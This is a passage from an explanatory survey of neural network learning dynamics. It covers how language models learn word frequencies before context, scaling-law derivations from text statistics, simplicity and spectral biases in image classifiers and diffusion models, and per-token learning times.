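Chang, Tu and Bergen extended the method from averages for each word to a million individual tokens, each in its own context. They trained the same model five times with different starting points and data orders. They measured forgetting as the total amount by which a token's surprisal rose after earlier falls.

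| Property of a token's learning curve | Variation explained by token frequency | Further variation explained by 5-gram probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% |
| Surprisal late in training | 26.8% | 32.5% |
| Forgetting | 8.3% | 14.9% |

A token's frequency largely determines when its surprisal first falls, but local context has more influence on whether the improvement lasts. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models learn more frequent tokens sooner on average.

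Part of this effect comes from how age of acquisition is defined. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the surprisal of each "the" is 15.6 bits under random guessing and 4.3 bits under word frequencies alone. Even if the model eventually predicted "the" perfectly, the halfway point would be 7.8 bits, which the model can pass without using any context. For common words, age of acquisition therefore mostly reflects when the model learns that they are common.

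Knowing a word includes knowing where it does not belong. Ficarra and colleagues found that word frequency explained about 61% of the variation in age of acquisition when they measured learning in contexts where the word occurs, but only about 6% when they used contexts where it does not.

The order of the training text is not the main cause of the rises and falls in individual tokens' learning curves. In Chang, Tu and Bergen's experiments, a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. The runs used different text orders, so the researchers conclude that some learning depends on what a model has learned before.

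Separate training runs also agree most on frequent words. Fehlauer and colleagues compared full predictions across five runs of each Pythia model. The runs were most alike during the unigram stage, then diverged as they began to use context. Runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again. When the next token was rare, however, the runs' predictions differed more at the end of training than before it began.

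The optimizer, the procedure that uses errors to update parameters, also affects how strongly word frequency determines the order of learning. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that plain gradient descent reduces the loss on rare words much more slowly than on common ones. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, narrows this gap by rescaling the updates for each parameter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, report that models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, learn rare and common items more evenly than models trained with Adam.

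Adam's rescaling has the side effect of lowering the predicted probabilities of very rare tokens. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent update sizes. For a rare token, this average is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the large upward correction more than the many small downward ones that follow. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) proved for a simplified relative of Adam that the token's probability settles below its true frequency, whatever the learning rate. If the token appears at regular intervals, its probability settles at 77% of its true frequency when it appears once per averaging period, and at 22% when it appears once every five periods.

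With batches of 4,096 tokens and a common Adam setting, the formula implies a substantial bias for tokens rarer than about 1 in 80,000. With batches of 2 million, the threshold would be about 1 in 40 million, so in large training runs the bias may matter only for extremely rare tokens. Kar's experiments used a unigram model and a small language model trained on artificial data.

### Why longer contexts need more data

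Word frequencies are easy to estimate from a small sample. The effect of a word twenty positions back is much harder to detect because it is weaker and coincidences can hide it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* uses this difference to predict how quickly a model's loss falls as its training data grows. The prediction needs only two measured properties of the text.

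- **γ describes how much a longer context helps.** Let Hₙ be the average surprisal of an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. As n grows, Hₙ approaches a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as n^−γ.
- **β describes how quickly connections fade with distance.** For each pair of tokens, count how often they occur n positions apart and subtract how often chance alone would put them there. The strongest pattern in these differences shrinks roughly as n^−β.

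These exponents are different from the γ and β in earlier formulas. The prediction follows in three steps.

1. In a sample of D tokens, chance makes the measured correlations wrong by about 1/√D. To detect a correlation of 0.001, a model therefore needs about a million tokens.
2. A model can learn to use tokens n positions back only if n^−β is larger than about 1/√D. The longest usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)).
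3. If the model uses that context well, its remaining avoidable loss comes mainly from what it cannot see further back. Putting the usable context into n^−γ gives an avoidable loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

The exponent γ/(2β) thus corresponds to the data exponent in the Chinchilla scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns below follow from these measurements.

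| Text | γ | β | γ/(2β) | Data needed to double the usable context | Data needed to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 3.4 times as much | 36 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 3.7 times as much | 125 times as much |

The losses of models trained on increasing amounts of each text fell at close to the predicted rates. The researchers did not adjust the exponent to fit those losses, but they needed trained models to estimate γ because most long contexts occur too rarely to count directly.

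The argument assumes that once a model can detect connections at some distance, it quickly learns to use them. In the TinyStories experiments, the loss at short distances fell faster than the overall loss, as this assumption requires. But the usable contexts in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. Nobody has shown that the same rule holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and process whole books.

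### Shortcuts before facts

A model can also answer questions using word frequency instead of knowledge. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times as large, but France appears about three times as often in the text they examined. A model that always picks the more frequent name would therefore answer "France". This shortcut often gives the right answer, though, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often.

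At each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the model's choices from how often each name had appeared in training, which name came first in the question, and the true values. They then measured how much worse their predictions became when they left out each factor.

In small models with 163 million parameters, frequency dominated the answers first, and its influence peaked around step 200. The models then favoured whichever name stood in a particular position in the question. The true values began to guide their answers only later.

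Ordinary text alone was not enough for these small models to reach the last phase, so the researchers added example comparisons to the training data.

- When the examples made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never got beyond choosing by position.
- At 0.1%, all three phases appeared, and the true values began to matter around step 2,500.
- At 1%, the models went straight from frequency to the true values.

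When the researchers made the countries appear roughly equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the comparisons sooner. This is evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early shortcut. But choosing texts to balance the countries also changed the topics in the training data, which could account for part of the effect.

The order was similar in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which trained on natural text without added examples. On country size, the 32-billion model began to use the true values after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion model after about a trillion. The 1- and 7-billion models kept relying on position throughout their main training stage. Chan and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, but the smaller models might have learned the task with more training.

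Partial knowledge does not easily explain the largest model's early answers. At its first available checkpoint, frequency was the main influence on its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. Some phases were missing on some tasks, but those that appeared mostly kept the same order. In the small models, a bias towards familiar names shrank during training but never disappeared.

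### A common word in an unexpected place

The rule that frequent words are learned first is hardest to apply when a common word appears in a context where it rarely occurs. For example, "the" is one of the most frequent words in English, but it almost never follows another "the", as it does in the name of the British band The The.

Suppose again that "the" makes up 5% of a text, and that it follows another "the" once in 10,000 cases. On the second word of the band's name, a model that uses only word frequencies has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, and one that has learned two-word patterns has a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The second model does 9 bits worse on this token but better overall, because moving probability away from "the" lowers its surprisal by about 0.07 bits on nearly every other word that follows "the". Over 10,000 cases, these small gains add up to far more than 9 bits. A model that also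 learns the band's name can bring the surprisal back down in sentences about music.

Learning order therefore depends more on patterns than on individual words. A model learns the overall frequency of "the" early, the rule against repeating it later, and exceptions such as the band name "The The" later still. When the model learns the rule, the surprisal of the second "the" in the band's name rises, which Chang, Tu and Bergen's measure would count as forgetting. They point out that such a rise need not mean the model has got worse.

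An early age of acquisition can also be misleading. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens that were in the earliest 1% by this measure but the lowest 1% by 5-gram probability. For 89% of these, surprisal reached its minimum within 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. Most were probably not common words, since the model's predictions for 96% were never more than 5% better than random guessing. They appeared to be learned early only because the model never learned to predict them well.

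Models also make the opposite mistake and predict a common word where a rarer one fits better. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that many language models have a single direction in their final layer that encodes overall word frequencies. The further a model's internal state points along this direction, the more its prediction favours common words. This influence is strong at the start of a passage and weakens as the context becomes more informative. When two unrelated articles were joined, the influence rose sharply again where the second began.

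In one arithmetic problem, a model with 3 billion parameters had to count the people at a birthday party, including the host. After "There are 4 friends", the model gave "invited" a probability of 16% but produced a comma instead, then left out the host. When the researchers reduced the influence of word frequency by 35%, "invited" became the most likely next word and the model answered correctly. Over about 1,500 problems, the same change raised accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%.

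That was the best of several strengths tried on the same problems, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two. Larger models generally rely less on word frequency once they have plenty of context. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the influence reversed slightly and pushed common words down.

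## Simple and intricate statistics in images and text

Like language models, networks trained on images learn simple statistics first. Researchers call this a simplicity bias, but they use the term for two different things.

**Spectral bias** is a network's tendency to fit the smooth part of its target function before the rapidly varying part. The smooth part changes slowly as the input changes, while the rapidly varying part rises and falls many times over the same range.

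**Distributional simplicity bias** is about which statistics of the data a network uses. The simplest statistics of images are means, such as the average brightness of each pixel. Covariances are the next simplest and describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels and carry much of the information about edges and shapes.

A network can have the second bias without its function becoming more intricate. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained a single artificial neuron to separate two groups of points. The boundary between the groups stayed a straight line throughout training, but its direction changed in three stages.

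1. At first the direction depended only on m, the difference between the two groups' means.
2. It then moved towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the groups. This gives less weight to directions in which points of the same group differ widely.
3. Finally, fourth-order statistics tilted the line towards the best possible boundary.

The frequencies in spectral bias are those of the waves that make up a learned function, not how often a pattern occurs in the data or how fine the detail in an image is. For example, a classifier's confidence that it sees grass could rise smoothly with the amount of fine texture, so a low-frequency function can depend on fine detail. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) distinguishes a function's frequencies from the fineness of detail in an image and finds spectral bias in modern image classifiers.

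### Smooth functions first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the range of inputs and the fastest 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. Squared error grows with the square of a wave's height, so fitting the fastest wave would have removed 100 times as much loss as fitting the slowest.

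One explanation is that a network needs large parameters to produce steep slopes, and training enlarges them only gradually. Rahaman and colleagues found that the parameters did grow as the network fitted faster waves. Rapidly varying functions also require more precise parameters. When they slightly disturbed the parameters of a trained network, its fit to the fast waves worsened most.

The same order appeared with images of handwritten digits. The researchers added rapidly varying noise to the correct answers. The network had fitted the correct answers by about step 200, but its performance on them got worse as it then fitted the noise.

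Spectral bias depends on the network's activation function, which each neuron typically applies to the sum of its inputs. The common ReLU function outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) compares ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises and then returns to zero, so that each neuron responds only to a narrow range of sums.

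For a simplified network with n neurons, they proved that the gap in learning speed between the fastest and slowest parts of the function grows by a factor of n⁴ with ReLU activations but stays bounded with a suitably scaled Hat activation. They then trained networks on the sum of three sine waves. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the low-frequency waves first, but the Hat network did not. The Hat network also started with larger random parameters, so this experiment alone can't show that the activation function caused the difference, but the proof supports that conclusion.

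### Classifying images from simple statistics

To test for distributional simplicity bias in larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues made three imitations, or "clones", of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. The simplest clone matched each class's mean and covariance but had no other structure, and its images looked like coloured noise. The other two came from image generators, one better than the other.

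The researchers trained copies of the same network on the real photographs and on each clone, then tested all of them on real photographs. The network trained on the simplest clone matched the accuracy of the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps, and the networks trained on the other two clones did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So the additional structure of real photographs made no difference to accuracy early in training.

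A network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, learned CIFAR-10 in the same order, so random starting parameters are not the only cause of that order. The single neuron also relied on simpler statistics when it had fewer training examples. The two better clones are less useful for identifying the exact stages of learning because they differ from real photographs in many statistics at once.

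The networks could have reached equal accuracy using different information. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what information networks use in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, by training them on real images and altering only the test images. A network that relies on means and covariances should fail in two predictable ways.

**Changing the simple statistics should change the answer.** The researchers altered images of one class so that, as a group, they had the mean and covariance of another. If the original class has mean m₁ and the target class m₂, each image x becomes

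T(x) = A(x − m₁) + m₂.

The matrix A converts the covariance of the first class into that of the second. Of the matrices that do this, the researchers chose the one that changes the images least. The altered airplanes, for example, have the means and covariances of birds but keep much of their original detail.

After 1,024 training steps, one type of network labeled over 40% of these images as the target class, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The figure rose well above 10% for every network tested, then fell later in training, often to below 10%, as the networks learned to recognize the original class from other features.

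A gentler alteration changed only the distribution of values at each pixel. In a photograph of a Pekinese altered this way to match goldfish, the dog was still clearly a dog, but its fur became reddish and the grass slightly darker. On CIFAR-10, these alterations had their greatest effect at about step 512.

**Removing more intricate statistics should do little harm early in training.** The researchers also generated images that matched the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. People could recognize the handwritten digits but not the airplanes or cats. Early in training, networks still classified many of the images correctly. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that preserved only single-pixel statistics than on images that also preserved covariances. On some data sets, networks briefly did better on the single-pixel images than on real ones.

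Accuracy on these artificial images usually declined later in training, though only slightly for simple data such as handwritten digits. Network size made little difference to the curves.

### The same order in text

Belrose and colleagues also proved that the stages in which language models learn n-grams are a form of distributional simplicity bias. Suppose we represent each position in a text by a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry is 1 for the token that occurs there and 0 for all the others. The mean of the entry for "of" is the frequency of "of" at that position. The product of that entry and the entry for "the" at the next position is 1 only when the text has "of the" there, so the mean of the product is the frequency of that pair. In the same way, longer n-grams correspond to higher-order statistics.

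The researchers then tested Pythia models on random text that had the right word frequencies or the right two-word frequencies but no other structure. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The later fall seems to come from in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to the text it has just read, rather than from a return to its earlier way of predicting. In the largest model, the loss at later checkpoints declined from the beginning to the end of a random passage.

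Counting n-grams becomes impractical beyond a few tokens. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead limited how many tokens could interact at once, wherever they were in the text. They built simplified transformers that combine information only by adding and squaring. With n layers, such a model can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, which is 3, 9 and 33 tokens for 2, 4 and 6 layers.

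These models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and then used to rewrite stories word by word, producing clones with limited interactions between tokens. The clone limited to 3-token interactions kept familiar phrases but lost the grammar of whole sentences, as in "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

The researchers then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and tested it on the clones. Its loss on the 3-token clone changed little after 10,000 steps, and its loss on the 9-token clone levelled off after about 30,000. Its loss on the 33-token clone was still falling at 100,000 steps. A small model trained to predict the next token showed the same pattern, with the loss on the simplest clones levelling off within 500 steps. Rende and colleagues caution that the rewriting may leave traces of the original stories,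 but in a check on two kinds of clone, rewriting for more than three times as long gave similar losses.

### How fast image generators learn each direction

In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) calculated the order in which a diffusion model learns patterns as it trains to remove noise from images. They used a linear network instead of the usual nonlinear one.

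1. **Only means and covariances matter.** The squared error of a linear network depends on the images only through these statistics. Photographs and structureless noise with the same mean and covariance would train it identically.
2. **Split the images into independent directions.** A direction is a pattern that can be added to the average image in different amounts, such as light on one side of a face and shadow on the other. We can choose directions whose amounts are uncorrelated. The variance λ of a direction measures how much its amount differs between images. In photographs of faces, high-variance directions describe coarse shape and low-variance ones describe fine texture.
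3. **Find the best way to remove the noise.** If the noise has variance σ², the best network multiplies the noisy signal along each direction by λ/(λ + σ²). It keeps directions that vary much more than the noise and suppresses those that vary much less.
4. **Follow the training.** With suitable starting parameters, the network learns each multiplier independently. In a two-layer network with learning rate η, a small multiplier grows exponentially at rate 8ηλ before levelling off. It reaches a midpoint between its starting and final values at time τ = ln 2/(8ηλ).
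5. **Generate images.** The model starts from pure noise and removes it little by little. Wang and Pehlevan calculated how much the resulting images vary along each direction at each stage of training. The time to reach the right variance follows approximately

τ ∝ λ^(−α), with α close to 1.

If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, the second takes 100^α times as long to learn. With α = 1, a model that learned the first direction in 1,000 steps would need 100,000 for the second. Wang and Pehlevan also measured α in nonlinear networks.

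| Model and data | α | Ratio of learning times |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | about 1 | about 100 |
| Fully connected network, artificial data, variance rising | 1.05 | 126 |
| Fully connected network, faces, variance rising | 0.48 | 9 |
| Fully connected network, faces, variance falling | 0.35 | 5 |
| Convolutional network, faces | about 0 | about 1 |

"Rising" and "falling" describe the variance of the images the model generates. An untrained model produces about the same variance in every direction, which is too little for the coarsest patterns and too much for nearly all the others. The fully connected network trained on faces had 57 rising directions and 2,914 falling ones, so in most directions learning meant removing excess noise.

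A fully connected network has a separate parameter for each connection between pixels and neurons. Most image generators of the kind studied here instead use convolutions, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. If a filter were as wide as the image, the linear theory would predict the same inverse-variance law, with faster learning overall. Changing a small filter, however, affects coarse and fine patterns together, because it alters how the network processes every neighbourhood in the image.

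In the convolutional network trained on faces, all the rising directions rose together, and the falling ones fell together somewhat later. This pattern seems to depend on the number of channels (sets of filter outputs). Networks with only 4 channels learned more slowly and in a clearer order, while networks with 128 learned most directions almost at once. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that the order may return in newer generators that work on compressed images with hundreds of channels, because it may depend on the number of channels in the network relative to the number in its input.

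### Image generators learn from easy to hard

The inverse-variance law describes the order in which a model learns directions within the covariance. Even a convolutional network that learns these directions together may learn the covariance before higher-order statistics. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) observed this order in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. They trained a standard convolutional diffusion model on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on photographs and on random images with the same mean and covariance. For about 1,000 steps, the model removed noise equally well from both. After that it did better on the photographs, so it had begun to use their higher-order structure. They found the same result with photographs of celebrities.

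To explain the order, the researchers analyzed artificial data with two hidden signals, where each example is a list of d numbers. The examples have unusually high variance along one direction. Along a second direction, they have ordinary variance but tend to fall into two clusters, which only higher-order statistics can reveal. A network with one neuron has to find both directions.

When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to both signals. Its overlap with each is about 1/√d, or 0.1 when d = 100. The push towards the high-variance direction is proportional to this overlap, and the push towards the clustered direction is proportional to the overlap cubed, which is 0.001. As a result, the network needs only slightly more than d examples to find the high-variance direction, but at least about d³ to find the clustered one. For d = 100,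 that is 100 examples compared with a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The gap can disappear if the two signals tend to occur together. Finding the high-variance direction can then lead the network to the clustered one after a similar number of examples. This may help explain why real diffusion models learn higher-order structure much sooner than the d³ rule suggests. For a greyscale CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, d³ is about a billion.

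### What appears first in a picture

The fully connected generator produced rough outlines of faces early in training, under heavy noise, and added details later. If training stopped too soon, the generated images would have the right overall layout, colour and lighting but poor fine texture. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain familiar errors in generated images, such as malformed letters and finger joints.

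Models should also learn small objects late, because the loss weights all pixels equally. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, an earring of 2 by 2 pixels covers only 0.4% of the area. Getting the background brightness slightly wrong can increase the loss more than leaving out the earring. If few people in the photographs wear earrings, the training signal is even weaker.

However, models sometimes learn local detail before coarse layout. The convolutional generator at first produced patches that looked coherent close up but did not form a face. Small filters can learn that neighbouring pixels tend to match before the network learns where the eyes and mouth belong.

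A model may also learn how much texture an image has before it learns where the texture goes. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. The waves' amplitudes, or strengths, determine how much coarse and fine variation the image has, and their phases, or positions, determine where they line up to form edges. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports that networks learn to use amplitudes before phases, based on tests with images whose phases had been swapped between classes.

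The order in which a model learns features is separate from the order in which the finished model draws them. A trained diffusion model usually settles the coarse structure of an image before the fine detail, even if it learned both at the same time. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this coarse-to-fine order for models that work directly on pixels. During training, models learn details that belong only to particular training images much later than general features, according to *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026).

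### Are simple patterns favoured, or just more common?

In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks have no bias toward simplicity and just learn whatever patterns occur most often. Smooth and low-order patterns might be especially common, either in nature or because of how people collect data, and this would make networks appear to have both biases.

Simple patterns in text are more common partly because longer phrases contain shorter ones. "Because of the", for example, can never occur more often than "of the". Belrose and colleagues make the same point about images with pixel values between 0 and 1, where the average product of two pixels can't exceed the average of either one. Observing what a model learns first from natural text therefore can't fully separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of frequency.

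The inverse-variance law also partly supports the suggestion. Under this law, the order in which the linear model learns directions depends only on their variance. Coarse structure comes first because it has more variance in natural images, and if fine texture varied more, the model would learn that first. The law still held in Wang and Pehlevan's experiments with artificial data, where they assigned variances to random directions that were neither coarse nor fine. However, high variance is not quite the same as frequent occurrence, because a direction can be present in every image and still account for little of the loss.

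This may be relevant to a puzzle that Biderman and colleagues describe. OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, seems to learn one spatial dimension after another. Its early predictions resemble its final ones flattened in the way that preserves the most variance. It looks as if the model learns the directions with the most variance first, but the researchers consider it an open question which simplicity bias, if any, explains this.

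Controlled experiments show that how often a pattern appears in the data can't fully explain when a model learns it. In Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, every wave was present throughout the data, yet the network learned the fast waves last, even when fitting them would have reduced the loss more. In Bardone and colleagues' data, every example contained both signals. Their proof holds for any fixed strengths of the two signals, as long as the signals are independent and the number of dimensions is large enough. Hong and colleagues removed spectral bias by changing the activation function, so the learning order doesn't come from the data alone.

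*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test with four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. Each is labelled with two binary digits, so there are 256 ways to assign the labels. In a simple assignment, the first digit gives the colour and the second gives the shape, while other assignments follow no such rule. Networks with the same starting parameters and training settings favoured the simpler assignments, although the four objects were always equally common.

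Simple features have an advantage beyond being learned early. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment in which networks fully learned a difficult feature before they began to learn an easy one. Learning the difficult feature first reduced the easy feature's dominance in the networks' internal representations but did not eliminate it.

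Frequency could still explain the result of the test with coloured shapes, because a rule is simple partly because a single pattern covers many cases. Under the simple rule, "blue means 0" applies to two of the four objects, so that pattern appears twice as often as any one object.

A better experiment would correct for this difference. Researchers could insert sequences of three binary symbols into ordinary text, with all eight combinations equally common, and follow each sequence with a binary answer. The answer would copy the first symbol in one version and indicate whether the number of ones is odd in the other. Either rule saves one bit per answer, but the second depends on all three symbols. Each value of the first symbol appears in half of the examples, while each full combination appears in only an eighth. Giving the model four times as many examples of the odd-number rule would therefore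 make the patterns needed for each rule equally frequent. If the model still learned the copying rule first, frequency could not explain the order.

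## The loss divided by token, subject and population

A model's average loss is a weighted sum. We can divide a text into groups of any kind, such as single tokens, subjects or the countries its writers come from, and

average loss = Σ (group's share of the tokens) × (average loss in that group).

The average loss can improve while the loss on one group of tokens gets worse. If the loss falls by 0.05 bits on 90% of the tokens and rises by 0.2 bits on the other 10%, the average falls by 0.025 bits. Tracking the loss on individual tokens during training shows when a model learns to predict them. Comparing the loss across subjects or populations shows which kinds of text gain most from larger models and more data.

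### A learning time for each token

Wang and colleagues recorded the loss on each token of a test text at many points in training. Typically the loss on a token stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. They fitted each token's curve with a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, here running downhill:

loss at step t = final loss + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ))).

Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is the learning time, the step by which half of the drop has happened. If the loss on a token falls from 6 bits to 1, with τ = 20,000 steps and λ = 0.001, it is 5.4 bits at step 18,000, 3.5 at step 20,000 and 1.6 at step 22,000.

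The average loss, by contrast, falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. The researchers concluded that the average is smooth because the loss on different tokens drops at different times. The individual curves rule out the possibility that the loss on every token falls as a power law. The smoothness also doesn't seem to come from the training procedure, for example from its randomness, because the loss on a given token dropped at nearly the same time when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

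The researchers ran the same analysis for all three comparisons described earlier, which varied the training steps, the amount of data and the model size. The models in the data comparison had 290 million parameters. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each amount of data and each model size.

The average of the fitted sigmoids closely matched the average loss, but this is a weak test because the sigmoids were fitted to the same losses. A stronger test gave every token the same average drop and kept only the differences in learning time. This still reproduced how fast the average loss fell in all three comparisons, and also in much smaller models with 19 million parameters, across several data mixtures and two ways of dividing text into tokens. The shape of the overall curve therefore depends mainly on how many tokens the model is learning at each point, which is large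 early on and then declines roughly as a power law.

### Which tokens come first

Wang and colleagues sorted the test tokens by subject and compared average learning times. The model learned books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics and knowledge-heavy text, then reasoning and question answering, and finally code. The subjects differed mainly in when the model learned them. The typical drop in loss was within 5% of the overall median in every subject and had nearly the same shape.

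Frequent tokens were learned earlier than rare ones, as in the word-frequency studies described above. The researchers also measured how much context each token needs, defined as the shortest context that gives 90% of the full context's predictive performance. Tokens that need only a few preceding words were learned first, and learning times kept rising with the amount of context needed, up to the group that needs more than 256 tokens.

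These three orders overlap. A model may learn code late, for example, because code contains rare symbols, because a variable's name can depend on a line far above, or because the corpus contained less of it. Wang and colleagues mention the balance of the corpus as one possible reason why Chinese tokens came slightly later than English ones, and that balance could also affect the order of subjects. The order of subjects also describes only averages, so even if a model learns code later overall, it can learn to close a bracket long before it learns to finish a difficult sentence in a novel.

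To control the difficulty directly, the researchers trained a small transformer on arithmetic. Each example was an expression of additions, subtractions and multiplications, with results that wrap around after 22, as hours do on a clock. The expressions came in ten lengths, and the loss was computed only on the answer. When all ten lengths were equally common, the model still learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. The average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law, which supports the idea that the mixture of difficulties shapes the overall curve.

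This is better evidence for an effect of complexity than the order of subjects is, because all lengths were equally common. But it doesn't fully separate complexity from frequency. There are far fewer possible short expressions than long ones, so each short one recurs more often, and the long ones are built from the same operations.

The researchers then changed the mixture so that the shortest expressions made up about 65% of the examples and the longest only 0.6%. The model learned individual test examples in a similar order in both runs, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation covers only the 5,955 of 10,000 examples whose drop in loss occurred within the observed period in both runs, and the order was less consistent among examples learned late.

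### Speeding up training by changing the data

If a model learns each token at a particular stage, training should go faster when the data contains more of what the model is about to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this by stopping the arithmetic training at three points and continuing it with altered mixtures. They moved 10 percentage points of the mixture from examples the model had learned long before to examples with a particular learning time.

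The extra examples helped most when their learning times were close to the point where training resumed. Examples from much earlier or later stages made little difference. With the best-matched examples, the model reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast when training resumed a quarter of the way through the original run, and 5.6 times as fast when it resumed three quarters of the way through. More of the drops came early, but they were no larger or sharper than before.

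The gain was much smaller on natural text. The researchers estimated when a model with 290 million parameters learned each of a billion tokens, then ranked passages by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked passages and fewer of the low-ranked ones, the test loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. In another experiment, they kept adjusting the mixture according to how much each passage's loss was likely to fall next, and training became about 12% faster.

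The difference is probably partly because a passage of real text mixes tokens from many stages, while each arithmetic example has only one answer to learn. Both experiments on natural text also used small models and short runs. They show that a model can learn some things sooner, but not whether it would eventually learn more.

### What learning times leave open

The comparison of model sizes can't separate a lack of capacity from a lack of training. Every model saw 10 billion tokens, which is about 25 tokens per parameter for the smallest and fewer than 2 for the largest. If a token's loss drops only in the larger models, the smaller ones may lack the capacity to learn the pattern. But larger models also learn more from each example, so the smaller ones might have reached the same loss after 100 billion tokens. To find out, researchers would have to keep training the small models until their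 loss on that token stopped falling.

The long run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model is more informative about capacity because the model saw 200 tokens per parameter. Even in that run, the loss on some tokens never clearly dropped. The model may have lacked the capacity to learn them or needed still more examples, or there may have been nothing to learn.

A single learning time can also oversimplify how a model learns a token. Michaud and colleagues found with the Pythia models that the loss on a token often improves at several model sizes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, show why with a model that adds two three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by their loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions. They then divided each change in loss by the directions in which the model's parameters had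 moved, and grouped the digits again for each direction. This also revealed a group of digits that depend on carrying. The same digit can therefore depend on two skills that the model learns at different times, and a single sigmoid would capture only the larger drop in loss or blend the two drops.

### Noise or underfitting

A high loss on a token can mean that the model has failed to learn something or that the token is unpredictable. Consider the final numbers in these two sentences:

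- "The first digit of my locker code is 7."
- "The atomic number of gold is 79."

Suppose a model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 in the first sentence, and gives "79" a probability of 1/4 in the second. The surprisals are 3.3 bits and 2 bits. If the code is random, the first prediction is as good as possible and all 3.3 bits are noise, while almost all of the 2 bits on "79" are avoidable. The model underfits the token with the lower loss, so searching for underfitting among the tokens with the highest loss would pick the wrong one.

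Checking whether a model's probabilities are accurate on average doesn't solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a model that always predicts the overall word frequencies passes this check. Such a model ignores the preceding text, but when it gives "the" a probability of 5%, "the" does come next 5% of the time.

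A more useful approach is to compare a small model with a larger one. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) attributes a small model's uncertainty about a token to a lack of knowledge if a much larger model is confident about the same token. If the larger model is also unsure, the token counts as approximately unpredictable. The second label is provisional because it includes everything the larger model has failed to learn.

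*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting with smaller random parameters lowers the average loss, mostly through large gains on a minority of tokens. The gains were greatest on moderately to highly difficult tokens. They were smaller on the most difficult ones, which were typically fragments or rare symbols that the model failed to predict with either initialization. Many of these tokens are probably noise, but comparing two training methods can't prove it, because a better model might still predict them.

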